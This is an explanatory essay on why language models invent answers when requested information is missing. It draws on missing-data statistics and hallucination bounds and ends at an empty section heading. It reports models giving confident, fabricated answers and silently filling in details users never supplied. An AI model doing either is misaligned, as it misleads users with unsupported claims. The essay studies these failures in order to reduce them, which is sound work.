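# Teaching language models to report that requested information is absent

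## What it means to report that information is absent

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce new text. People use them to find things in documents, recall facts and carry out tasks with information the user supplies. When that information is missing, the useful response is to report that, but models often invent an answer in the same confident tone as a correct one. One suspected cause is the training data, because people rarely write down that something is not there.

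A tenant might ask a chatbot what pet deposit a lease requires. If the lease sets the deposit at $300, the model can quote it. But the tenant may have forgotten to attach the file, or may have attached only four pages of a nine-page lease. The whole lease may be there but contain no clause about pets. Or local law may forbid pet deposits, so the question rests on a mistake. The tenant's question is worded the same way in all five cases, and "$300" is a believable reply in each.

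### Kinds of absence

The right response depends on where the answer is missing from.

| Missing from | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The tenant attached no lease, or only some of its pages | Ask for the file or the other pages |
| The evidence | The complete lease has no clause about pets | "Not in this document" |
| The model's knowledge | The tenant attaches nothing and asks what a certain landlord usually charges | "I don't know" |
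| The world | The law forbids pet deposits, or nobody has yet set an amount | Correct the premise, or explain that no answer exists |

A missing attachment is the easiest gap to notice, and a request for the file takes the user a few seconds to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a small model to handle questions it cannot answer, calls for the model to decline to guess, then ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 released models carry out 86 everyday tasks for a simulated user, who held private details that the models could ask about. Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing details without asking or mentioning it, while GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state what they had assumed. Stating an assumption works tolerably well for a travel plan, since the user can reply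 that they have no car, but it works badly for a lease, because the model cannot sensibly assume the figure in a clause it has never seen.

Partial input is harder, because the model may have no sign that anything is missing. A page marked "4 of 9" shows that there are other pages, but according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), many tools that fetch material for a model return a first page or a capped list of results without indicating what they left out, and document search rarely reports how much of the relevant material it found. The person checking the answer can miss the gap too. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examines passages that use a term defined elsewhere in the source document, and recommends checking answers against the full source as well as the passage the model saw.

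When a model has a gap in its own knowledge, the answer exists but the model does not have it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Everyone has a birthday, so "there isn't one" would also have been false, and the only honest reply was "I don't know".

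Information can also be absent from the world, so that no file or further study of existing records would supply the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of tests of whether models know when not to answer, uses this distinction to separate questions with no agreed answer, which stay open whatever the user adds, from questions that the user can make answerable by adding information. For example, a model can work out how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram once the owner adds the dog's weight. Questions with false premises form a separate category, because the model can reply with a true statement, such as that the law forbids the deposit.

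Researchers call a question unanswerable when it has no correct answer, either given the supplied evidence or at all. By that definition the birthday question is answerable, even though DeepSeek-V3 could not answer it. A model can therefore fail to report absence by misjudging whether a question is answerable or whether it can answer the question itself.

### Why "I don't know" and "it is not there" are different claims

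"I don't know" is true whenever the model lacks the answer, but it tells the tenant nothing about the lease. "It is not there" is a claim about the lease that can be false, so the model needs grounds for it, just as it does for "$300". These grounds are unusual because the model must have seen every place where the clause could have been.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) makes this condition exact. Its example is a question about whether any paper in any track of a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in the title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. The answer is unknown if the list is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or if it is the official index of the main track, which is complete for that track but leaves out the others.

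Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the model has searched the evidence and found nothing, it may answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that the evidence lists everything within its scope and that scope covers the whole question. This answer is called a justified negative. If either condition fails, the model should answer "unknown".

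The wording of the tenant's question therefore matters. A complete lease shows what the lease requires but may not show everything the tenant owes, since the landlord could have put the pet terms in a separate addendum or in the building rules. A model that reads the whole lease and replies "you owe no pet deposit" has claimed more than its evidence supports.

Min and colleagues name the two possible errors: over-closure, which is answering "no" when the evidence supports only "unknown", and under-closure, which is answering "unknown" when the evidence supports "no". Over-closure could lead the tenant to bring home a dog based on only four of the lease's nine pages. Under-closure leaves a tenant who supplied the whole lease without the answer it plainly gives. The correct answer depends on whether the list is complete, so a model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" will make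 one of these errors.

### Hallucination, confabulation and abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. When they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, each model gave a different wrong answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, focus on whether an answer is supported rather than whether it is true. They use the term "unsupported commitment" for cases where a model gives a substantive answer although its internal state carries signs that the question is unanswerable. In the lease example, a model that writes "$300" without having seen the document may be right by luck, but the tenant still has no reason to rely on it. The definition therefore needs both ideas, and a hallucination is a plausible,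 confidently stated falsehood or unsupported claim.

A confabulation is a hallucination that takes the place of missing information. For example, a model confabulates if it was never given the lease but reports that the deposit is $500. If the lease sets the deposit at $300 and the model reports $500, that is a hallucination but not a confabulation, because the requested information was there.

Some researchers reserve the word for arbitrary errors. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe detection methods based on that sense, which sample several answers and check whether they agree, and they warn that such checks can miss consistent errors. Consistent errors do occur when information is missing. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) compared a model's answers to questions with and without their supporting context. Among 400 contexts,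 removing the text produced varied answers in 175 cases, a consistent wrong answer in 41, and the right answer, evidently from memory, in 54. Consistent answers therefore do not prove that the model had anything to base them on.

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks grounds for an answer. Besides a plain "I don't know", Kirichenko and colleagues count as abstentions responses that express uncertainty, point out which part of a question has no answer, or answer only the part that does. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses the term even more broadly, to include declining a request that conflicts with human values. Nguyen and colleagues treat such refusals separately, because whether a model knows enough to answer is separate from whether it should refuse a harmful request.

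A model can also fail by over-abstention, which means abstaining on a question it could have answered correctly. Declining every question would prevent hallucination but make the model useless.

### Where absence could enter training

An absence case is a training or test example whose correct response is that the requested information is missing. Developers train models in three broad stages, each with different data, and any stage could include absence cases. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which gives an unusually clear view of what a model learns from.

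In next-word pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, followed by smaller stages on selected text and long documents. The model sees absence reported only where someone wrote it down, such as a form with "none reported" in a box or a lease stating that no pet deposit applies. People usually don't mention what is absent. A lease without pet rules usually doesn't say that it has none, and a forum reader who can't answer a question usually posts nothing. Exercises that developers add to the text can also leave out absence. To prepare Olmo 3 for long documents, Ettinger and colleagues had another model write questions about scientific papers, some of which asked how many times a given word occurs in a section. The procedure chose words that were common in that section, so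 the answer is never zero.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on example prompts paired with the responses they want. Absence cases are easiest to add here because a developer can write them directly, for example by pairing a question about a lease that isn't attached with a response that asks for it. Such examples seem to be scarce. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the fine-tuning data of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. A set called CoCoNot, made of prompts with which a model should not simply comply, supplies 10,983 of roughly 939,000 prompts, or 1.2%. This figure is a rough guide at best to the share of absence cases, because CoCoNot also covers other reasons for not complying and the rest of the data may contain absence cases too.

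Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the effect in Tülu 3, a series of open models with a version saved after each training stage. Fine-tuning made the models better at abstaining on most kinds of question, but abstention dropped sharply when the context lacked a necessary detail, as in the unattached lease example. They suspect that the fine-tuning data contained too few such prompts, but they inferred this from the make-up of the data and did not retrain a model with more of them.

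In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, and training adjusts it toward those that score higher. The score may come from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or from a fixed rule that checks the answer, such as by comparing a number with the known solution. Many developers first train on pairs of better and worse responses. In one such pair, the better response could be "you haven't attached the lease" and the worse one an invented figure. With a fixed rule, an absence case needs a question without an answer and a rule that credits the model for noticing this. Problems chosen because a program can check the answer usually have an answer.

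Scoring can also encourage models to guess. As Terven and colleagues explain, if a mistake and an abstention earn the same score, any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. In the Tülu 3 tests, abstention got worse after reinforcement learning on mathematics and checkable instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that the clear-cut reward caused this, but the lack of training cases with absent information would be an equally plausible explanation.

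### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that models confabulate because their training data lack cases where the requested information is absent. If so, adding such cases should reduce confabulation without making models decline questions they can answer. One reason for doubt is that the mathematical analysis by Kalai and colleagues predicts hallucination even when the pretraining text has no errors and many abstentions. However, that result concerns models fresh from pretraining, and it applies most clearly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model could learn to recognise whether a file is attached.

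Nguyen and colleagues raise a different doubt. They studied ten models that often answered unanswerable questions, and found signals inside the models that the questions were unanswerable. They call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Training on more cases where the information is absent might still help such a model, but by giving it practice in acting on a signal it already has.

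The second hypothesis is that the way those cases went missing predicts where models confabulate. Statisticians call the process that decides which values people record the missingness mechanism. Values can be missing completely at random (MCAR), for reasons that depend only on observed data (MAR), or for reasons that depend on the unrecorded value itself (MNAR). Suppose tenants write online about pet deposits mainly when a landlord has charged them one. A model trained on their posts would nearly always see a question about pet deposits followed by a sum of money. If tenants of every sort had posted and a computer fault had deleted half the posts at random, the remaining posts would still show how often leases set no deposit.

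The second hypothesis makes a more specific prediction than the first. Confabulation should be common on subjects where people record a thing only when it exists, and rarer where a form requires them to write "none". The second hypothesis could be false even if the first is true, because confabulation might depend only on how many absence cases a model has seen, not on why they are scarce.

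## What missing-data theory says about training text

The second hypothesis draws on ideas from the statistics of surveys and medical trials, where researchers rarely get every answer they ask for. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when they can analyse the answers they have without modelling why the others are missing. The same conditions show how much can be learned from a body of text about how often things are absent.

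### The data and the record

Rubin's framework starts from the complete data, meaning every true value, recorded or not. An indicator marks each value 1 if it was recorded and 0 if not, and the analyst sees only the values marked 1. We can apply this to text by treating each question as a unit and its answer as the value.

| Part of the framework | Symbol | In training text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | y | The true answer to every question, including "no answer exists" |
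| Indicator | m | Whether anyone wrote that answer down |
| Model of the data | f, with parameters θ | How common each answer is, such as the share of leases that set no pet deposit |
| Missingness mechanism | g, with parameters φ | How likely people are to write each answer down |

"No answer exists" counts as a value here. If a lease sets no pet deposit, the data has a gap only if nobody records that fact.

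The three mechanisms differ in what the probability of a recording pattern, g(m | y; φ), depends on:

- **MCAR:** g(m | y; φ) is the same for every y. Recording has nothing to do with the answers.
- **MAR:** g(m | y; φ) is the same for any two versions of y that agree on the recorded values. Recording may depend on what the analyst can see, but not on what the analyst can't.
- **MNAR:** g(m | y; φ) changes with the unrecorded values, even when the recorded ones stay the same.

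Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) applied these categories to translated text in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* Translators may skip a sentence because the original is difficult. That gap is MAR because the original is still available to explain it. If a sentence is translated and the translation is then deleted because of its content, the gap is MNAR. Mielke and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by using only passages that existed in every language they compared. They could do this because a passage in one language shows what is missing in another, but most training text has no parallel version to check against.

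The definitions have also changed. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) reports that Rubin's 1976 paper does not use the term MCAR and defines MAR only for the recording pattern that actually occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The stricter version suits training data better because developers keep collecting text from the same sources.

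### When an analyst can ignore the mechanism

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate θ, the share of leases that set no pet deposit. The likelihood of a given θ is the probability of seeing the record that the analyst has. Since the unrecorded values could have been anything, the likelihood adds up all the possibilities:

L(θ, φ) = Σ f(y; θ) × g(m | y; φ)

The sum runs over every version of the complete data that agrees with the recorded values. Under MAR, g is the same in every term, so it moves outside the sum:

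L(θ, φ) = g(m | y; φ) × Σ f(y; θ)

The factor in front multiplies the likelihood of every θ by the same amount, so it does not change which θ fits best. The analyst can therefore leave out g if θ and φ are distinct, meaning that the value of one does not restrict the value of the other. For claims about how an estimate would vary across repeated samples, Rubin also required the observed data to be "observed at random", which together with MAR amounts to MCAR.

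An analysis that can ignore the mechanism still has to account for the missing cases. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rented buildings, large landlords own half and small landlords own the other half. The lease sets no deposit in 100 of the large landlords' buildings and 300 of the small landlords', or 40% overall. Tenants post the terms online for 90% of the large landlords' buildings and 10% of the small landlords', regardless of the terms. The posts therefore cover 500 buildings, and 120 of them, or 24%, are reported as having no deposit.

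The 24% is wrong, but the posts give the right share for each type of landlord. It is 20% for large landlords (90 out of 450) and 60% for small ones (30 out of 50). An analyst who knows which type of landlord owns each of the 1,000 buildings can average the two shares and recover 40%, without knowing how often tenants post.

This works only because the analyst has a second piece of information about every building. Lu and Copas (2004), in *Missing at Random, Likelihood Ignorability and Model Completeness*, point out that MAR and MCAR are the same condition when the data consist of a single variable, because if the chance of leaving an answer unrecorded does not depend on the answer, neither does the chance of recording it. They also prove that for a broad class of models, which includes a simple split between "has an answer" and "has none", the mechanism is ignorable only if it is MAR. Little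 (2021), in *Missing Data Assumptions*, describes one of the exceptions outside that class. But if the analyst has only the recorded answers, any difference between how often people record presence and how often they record absence will bias the result.

### A thousand questions

In a hypothetical example, there are 1,000 questions about pet deposits, one per building, and nothing else is known about the buildings. The lease sets a deposit in 600 cases. In the other 400 it sets none, so the question has no answer. People write down 90% of the deposits but only 5% of the absences.

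| | Questions | Recording rate | Written down | Not written down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an answer | 600 | 90% | 540 | 60 |
| No answer exists | 400 | 5% | 20 | 380 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 560 | 440 |

The text contains 540 answers and 20 statements of absence, so absence makes up 3.6% of the records, when the true share is 40%. A model that matched the text perfectly would learn that absence is about eleven times rarer than it is.

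Anyone who knew the recording rates could correct this. Dividing 540 by 0.9 gives 600, and dividing 20 by 0.05 gives 400, which restores the 40%. But the rates describe how people behave, and no one can work them out from the 560 records alone.

If people never write down absences, this correction doesn't work even when the rates are known. The text then has 540 answers and no statements of absence, so there are no examples of absence to give more weight to.

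### Why the text cannot reveal the mechanism

The same 560 records could come from a world in which absence really is rare. Suppose about 964 of the 1,000 questions have an answer and 36 do not, and people write down 56% of each kind. The text again contains 540 answers and 20 statements of absence, but this time the mechanism is MCAR and the 3.6% is correct. Many other worlds would produce the same text:

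| True share with no answer | Share of answers written down | Share of absences written down |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 100% |
| 3.6% | 56% | 56% |
| 20% | 67.5% | 10% |
| 40% | 90% | 5% |
| 46% | 100% | 4.3% |

The top row assumes that all 440 unrecorded questions have answers, and the bottom row assumes that none do. Even this range depends on knowing that there were 1,000 questions. A survey has a list of the people it contacted, so a missing reply shows up as a blank, but web text has no list of the questions nobody wrote about. Without the total, the 560 records fit any true share above 0% and below 100%.

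Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data has a MAR counterpart that fits the recorded data exactly as well. They split the MNAR model into two parts, one describing the recorded values and the recording pattern, the other describing the unrecorded values, and replace the second part with one that satisfies MAR. The fit stays the same because the second part only concerns values that nobody saw.

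In the example, the MNAR model implies that 380 of the 440 unrecorded questions have no answer, while its MAR counterpart implies about 16. The text provides no evidence for one number over the other. Statistical tests of MAR against MNAR exist, but as Molenberghs and colleagues explain, their results hold only if the particular MNAR model under test is right.

Collecting more text in the same way would not help either. Absence would still make up 3.6% of the records, so the developer would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

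### Telling an absent value from an unrecorded one

A similar problem arises in tables, where a blank cell can mean either that a value was not recorded or that none exists. In a product catalogue, a laptop's battery life may be blank because someone forgot to enter it, but a book's is blank because books have no batteries. Software that fills in missing values usually treats both as forgotten, so it may give the book a battery life of ten hours. A language model does something close to this when it confabulates.

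Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Impute*, try to distinguish values that do not exist from values that exist but were lost in recording. In their setup, a cell shows a value only if the value exists and the recording process did not lose it. If a share c of the cells in a column have no value to record, and the process loses a share p of the remaining values at random, the share of cells that show a value is (1 − c) × (1 − p).

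This matches the case of the 1,000 questions where nobody writes down absences, except that a table also has a row for every question. The 540 answers fill 54% of the rows. If the developer knows that recording loses 10% of the answers, the share of questions that have an answer is 1 − c = 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6, so 40% have none. The developer can calculate this share from a complete list of questions and one recording rate, even though the table contains no statements of absence.

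Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of recovery is possible in two situations, both of which require ordinary losses to be MCAR. Either the analyst knows the loss rate for each column, or all columns share one unknown loss rate and some of them always have a true value. For instance, every building has an address, so if 10% of the addresses are blank, the shared loss rate is 10%. That reasoning is plausible when a faulty file transfer causes the losses, but much less plausible for text that people choose to write, because they have different reasons for mentioning an address and a deposit.

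Their method, Diff-Joint, also has to decide which blanks are real absences. It trains a model on the table, has the model fill each blank many times, and treats widely varying guesses as evidence that no value exists. In a synthetic dataset with 10% of values lost at random, the method found 92% of the true absences, and 73% of the cells it labelled absent were truly absent. When the loss rate rose to 40%, those figures fell to 77% and 44%, so more than half of the cells it labelled absent had real values that had gone unrecorded.

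Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on hospital emergency records. The records did not label true absences, so the researchers added them by rule. At a 10% loss rate, Diff-Joint correctly restored 72% of the blanks in the tested columns, against 64% for the best method that always fills in a value. At 40%, Diff-Joint restored 70% and the best always-fill method 74%, since filling in a value is right more often when more of the blanks are lost values.

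For some kinds of fact, varied guesses are also weak evidence that a value does not exist. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday varied too, so their spread alone would not distinguish his birthday from a nonexistent value, such as a book's battery life.

### What a developer can do

Missing-data theory points to four remedies. Two of them bring in new information, and the other two make the developer's assumptions explicit.

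The most direct remedy is to record absence when it occurs. If people in the example wrote down 90% of the absences as well as 90% of the answers, the text would contain 540 answers and 360 absences, and the share of absences would be 40% with no correction. People building training data can do this by keeping the "none" entries and empty fields that data cleaning often removes, and writing out what they mean. They can also have annotators read whole leases and note which common clauses are missing, so that each note is a justified negative.

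A developer can also sample the unrecorded cases and look up the answers. Suppose someone draws 44 of the 440 unrecorded questions at random and checks the leases. On average, 6 will have a deposit and 38 will not. Multiplying by ten gives 60 and 380, and adding the 540 and 20 already on record restores the split of 600 to 400. This works even if nobody writes down an absence, and it doesn't require knowing why people left the answers unrecorded.

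The sample has to be random and come from a list of questions that does not depend on the text, such as a register of buildings or a log of user questions. If the developer drops the questions that proved hard to settle, or keeps only the answerable ones, the original bias returns.

Where looking things up is too expensive, the developer can model the missing-data mechanism. The textbook section *Nonignorable missing data* shows the arithmetic with blood pressure readings that are missing for 12.2% of patients. If a reading of 100 occurs in 1.5% of the recorded cases and 5.8% of the missing ones, then it occurs in 2% of all cases, and a patient with that reading has a 65% chance of having it recorded. The 5.8% is an assumption, and both the 2% and the 65% depend on it.

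In training data, the equivalent is to weight each example by one divided by its estimated recording rate, so an answer would count 1.1 times and a statement of absence 20 times. A developer could estimate the rates by comparing forum posts with an official register of the same buildings. Small errors in these estimates can distort the result. If people write down 10% of absences and the developer assumes 5%, the corrected share of absences is 40% when the true share is 25%. Heavy weights also make a model see the same 20 examples many times, which may teach it those 20 buildings rather than how to recognise an absence.

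The last option is to accept that the mechanism is unknown and report results under several assumptions about it, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. A developer could train one model on each of three training sets, with absence cases making up 4%, 20% and 40% of the examples, and test every model on question sets with different shares of absence. If one model does well on all the tests, the unknown share hardly matters. If the ranking changes from one test to the next, the developer at least knows that the choice of model depends on the unknown share.

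### Where the analogy breaks down

Rubin's framework concerns an analyst who wants to estimate something like a single share. A language model learns which responses are likely after each prompt, and prompts contain clues. Let π be the true chance that no answer exists, given everything in the prompt. If people write down answers at rate a and absences at rate b, then among the written examples that match the prompt, the share of absences is

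bπ / (bπ + a(1 − π))

With a at 90% and b at 5%, the odds of absence in the text are 18 times lower than they should be. When π is 40%, the rate of absence in the text is 3.6%. When π is 90% the rate is 33%, and when π is 99% it is 85%. Selective recording therefore does most of its damage where the prompt leaves real doubt, and much less where the prompt makes absence nearly certain, as when a tenant asks about an attached lease and no file is there.

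If b is zero, there are no absence cases for any prompt, however clear, and the model has to generalise from other text. The formula also assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Real models only approximate them, and fine-tuning changes them further, so only tests on models can show whether the mechanism predicts their errors.

The framework also assumes that every recorded value is correct, but people post mistakes, including unjustified claims that information is absent. When statements of absence are scarce and each one counts 20 times, each unjustified claim also counts 20 times.

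A bigger difference is that the questions people ask a model are not a random sample of the questions they could ask. A tenant whose lease states the deposit on the first page doesn't need to ask about it. Suppose tenants ask a chatbot about 10% of the 600 leases that set a deposit and 35% of the 400 that do not. The chatbot gets 60 questions with an answer and 140 without, so the answer is absent for 70% of the questions. Even if a developer correctly estimated the 40% rate of absence across all leases and trained the model to match it, the model would overestimate how often an answer is present. On the website of a landlord who always charges a deposit, the same training could make the chatbot abstain too often.

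For this reason, a developer who has to choose a single share of absence cases should match the share expected among users' future questions. Logs of past questions can help estimate that share, but they have a missingness mechanism too, because people stop asking a chatbot the kinds of questions it has answered badly.

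## Why a model trained on true text still guesses

Even if every statement in the training text were true and people wrote "I don't know" whenever they lacked an answer, a model pretrained on that text would still invent some facts. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and people keep writing down facts that no earlier text contains. The model can't have learned those facts, so to predict well it has to give some probability to many statements that could be true. When it generates text, it can produce one of those statements as a guess.

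### How many facts the model has not seen

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of its examples is someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn the rules and apply them to new numbers.

A hypothetical training set contains 1,000 true statements about the birthdays of 400 people, of whom 200 appear once and 200 four times each. The missing mass is the probability that the next such statement, drawn from the same source, gives a birthday that is not in the set. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but the Good-Turing estimate approximates it by dividing the number of singleton facts, those that appear exactly once, by the number of statements. Here that is 200 / 1,000, or 20%.

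To see why this works, we can remove one statement and check whether the other 999 contain the same fact. If the fact is a singleton, they do not, so the statement would have been new. That happens for 200 of the 1,000 statements, or 20%. Half the people appear only once, but the share is 20% because it counts statements, not people.

The Good-Turing estimate predicts only what the same people would write next, so it cannot reveal what they leave unrecorded. If nobody ever writes that a lease sets no pet deposit, leases without one add nothing to the missing mass, however many there are.

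Collecting more text does not necessarily reduce the share of singletons, the facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a few items are very common and most are rare, and that the share of items that appear only once often stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also delete duplicate documents, which can leave a repeated fact with a single mention.

### Why a calibrated model guesses

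A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate text. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text.

In the birthday example, about 20% of future statements will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give at least about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data, and it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates.

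Kalai and Vempala prove a general version of this argument. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration runs from 0 to 1. The bound is useful only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for sentences about who ate what and where. For birthdays, the third term alone is 300/364, or 82%, so this version guarantees nothing.

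The bound cannot be much higher than the singleton share. Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than that share. The model memorises the training facts and spreads a total probability equal to the singleton share evenly over everything it has not seen.

The proof assumes that the world doesn't change, that the training documents are true, independent and contain at most one fact each, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala expect hallucination to be at least as common in messier conditions, but they say that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might reduce it.

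### From generating responses to judging them

The *Nature* article by Kalai, Vempala and colleagues reaches a more general result by relating generation to the yes-or-no question of whether a response is valid. Half of the test cases are valid responses sampled from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from a set E of plausible errors. The language model classifies a response as valid if it would generate that response with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set.

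Theorem 1 states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The example in this table is a model that has never seen a certain person's birthday. It can respond only with one of the 365 dates, and it gives each the same probability.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| err | How often the model generates an error | 364/365 |
| err_iiv | The share of the test that the model misjudges | 1/2 |
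| \|V\|/\|E\| | Valid responses per possible error | 1/364 |
| δ | For the responses the model accepts, the gap between their total probability in the model and in real text | 0 |

The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge it rejects all of them. This is correct for every date except the true one, which makes up half the test. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 99.726%.

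The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two tasks. An error that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model rejects valid responses, calibration requires it to give the rejected group the same total probability as the group has in real text. The valid responses in that group can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

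Kalai and colleagues mention two models that never make errors, one that always answers "I don't know" and one that only repeats its training text. Both predict new text poorly. If writers always give the date, a model that always abstains has δ = 1, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for it.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it penalises a model for giving low probability to what people wrote. If the accepted responses had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty. A well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left. A δ near zero is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gives every response the same probability satisfies it.

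### The bound for questions and answers

Theorem 3 in the same article covers models that respond to prompts and may abstain. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so knowing one answer does not help with another. "I don't know" always counts as valid. The singleton share is now the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples, including abstentions. With at least 99% probability,

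err ≥ singleton share − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. This version does work for birthdays, since 2/364 is only 0.5%.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data. That figure is an approximation for very large training sets. The formula gives 18.9% for a calibrated model trained on a billion examples but only 7.7% for one trained on a million, mostly because the formula's third term subtracts 11.8 percentage points. The rate applies to questions asked as often as they occur in the training data, including questions about famous people's birthdays. When the model guesses a birthday it has never seen, it is nearly always wrong.

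When there are no singletons, the bound does not guarantee any hallucination. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article titles usually appear several times too, but models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. Follow-up experiments largely support the link between singletons and hallucination, but hallucination also has other causes.

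### Why abstentions in the text do not remove the errors

The bound by Kalai and colleagues holds even if the training text contains plenty of abstentions, and an example shows why.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 questions, each about a different person's birthday. In 500 cases the writer gave the correct date, and in the other 500 the writer replied "I don't know", so the singleton share is 50%. Nothing in the questions shows which reply will follow. When someone asks about a new person, a calibrated model says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise picks a date, which is almost always wrong.

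In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that behaves this way. If it has never seen the answer to a question, it abstains exactly as often as writers do and otherwise guesses at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton share. It also abstains at the writers' rate on questions whose answers it has memorised, so the abstentions in its training data leave it both guessing wrongly and abstaining when it knows the answer.

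"I don't know" in a text reflects what the writer didn't know, but the model needs to abstain when it lacks the answer itself. In the example, it would abstain on every new birthday and give every memorised one. This would make it more useful but worse at predicting text, because writers give dates for half of the people it has never seen.

If writers abstained on 900 of the 1,000 questions, the singleton share would fall to 10%, and the error rate would fall too. But the model would make fewer errors only because it abstained more often on all questions of that kind, without getting any better at distinguishing those it can answer correctly from those it can't. This counts against the simple form of the first hypothesis, that a shortage of absence cases causes confabulation. For arbitrary facts, adding honest statements of ignorance to the pretraining text would not be enough to prevent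 it.

This conclusion depends on the model being calibrated, the facts being arbitrary, and the model having had no training after pretraining. Developers can deliberately break calibration in later training. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and Vempala reproduce. Developers could also choose training examples of missing information to match what the model hasn't learned, which ordinary text cannot do. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that survives later training to grading rules that reward guessing.

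The result also applies less strongly to a question about a lease. In Theorem 3, the rate at which writers abstain can vary between prompts. If people always ask for the file when a prompt has none attached, a calibrated model will do the same and make no errors on those prompts. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to hallucinate when the lease is attached, because it could check its answer against the document. But if pages are missing and nothing in the prompt shows it, the model can only match how often people answer in such cases.

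### Giving up calibration

A miscalibrated model can escape these bounds, but only if its miscalibration moves probability away from invented facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) contrasts two ways of changing a model's probabilities. Giving extra weight to chosen training examples concentrates probability on facts the model has seen. Differentially private training, which adds noise to protect individual records, can spread probability over facts the model has not seen.

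Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, link hallucination to innovation, which they define as giving any probability to statements outside the training data. In their framework, true statements are those that the source of the training text could produce. All the training statements are therefore true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. They also prove that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

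Suppose there are at most a million true statements and a billion statements that the model has not seen, all equally likely to be true. Then at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true. If the model spreads its probability widely over the unseen statements, most of it falls on false ones, and if it puts all of it on a single statement, that statement is almost certainly false. Das and Srivastava's bound implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. More training data does not change this unless it makes the model produce unseen statements less often.

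A model can still abstain, because "I don't know" does not count as a new statement if the training text contains it. It can also correctly state a sum it never saw in training, because the rules of arithmetic make some unseen statements more likely to be true than others. The theorem applies only where the model has no such clue about which unseen statements are true.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But the judges, one human and four language models, assessed only whether each new text could pass for a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about false facts.

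### Learning from true statements alone

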